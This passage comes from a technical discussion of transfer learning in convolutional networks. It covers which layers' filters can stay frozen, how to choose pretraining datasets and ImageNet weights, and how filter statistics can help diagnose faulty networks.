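The transfer experiments give little support to Gavrikov and Keuper's doubts about freezing early layers. Yosinski and colleagues froze the first two layers without hurting performance, and in ConvNeXt the filters from the first three layers were good enough to use throughout the network. Juodelyte and colleagues cite *Transfusion* as finding that medical networks reuse features mainly from the lowest two convolutional layers. Early filters can evidently differ between networks and still be interchangeable in practice.

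The type of layer is a better guide than its depth to whether its filters can be frozen. Depthwise filters from a well-trained network can usually stay frozen throughout, provided the pointwise layers can learn. Trockman and colleagues point out that this also saves time, because it removes one of the two gradient calculations in each depthwise layer. Fine-tuning is the safer default for pointwise layers and for the middle of an ordinary convolutional network. With very few images, the eight fixed shapes are worth trying.

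Recent studies choose a pretraining (source) dataset by comparing images or network outputs instead of filters. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) reports that the difference in pixel values between source and target images explained 89% of the variation in accuracy after fine-tuning. A measure of how strongly the source and target classes correlate, calculated with a pretrained ResNet-50, explained 97%. This suggests that matching the pretraining images to the task can help, contrary to the idea that any large dataset is good enough. But both figures measure how well a curve fits known results, and a fair test would be to predict accuracy for new datasets.

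Engineers often choose between several sets of ImageNet-trained weights for the same architecture. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) recommends the set whose outputs for familiar images vary in more independent directions, rather than automatically choosing the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. This variation also depends on what the network computes, including how it mixes channels.

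Filter statistics may still be useful for spotting faults. A network whose layers contain mostly filters that are near zero or still look random is suspect, although Gavrikov and Keuper did not measure whether such networks transfer worse. The most reliable way to choose among sound candidates is to fine-tune each one briefly on part of the target data and compare their accuracy on images held back from training.
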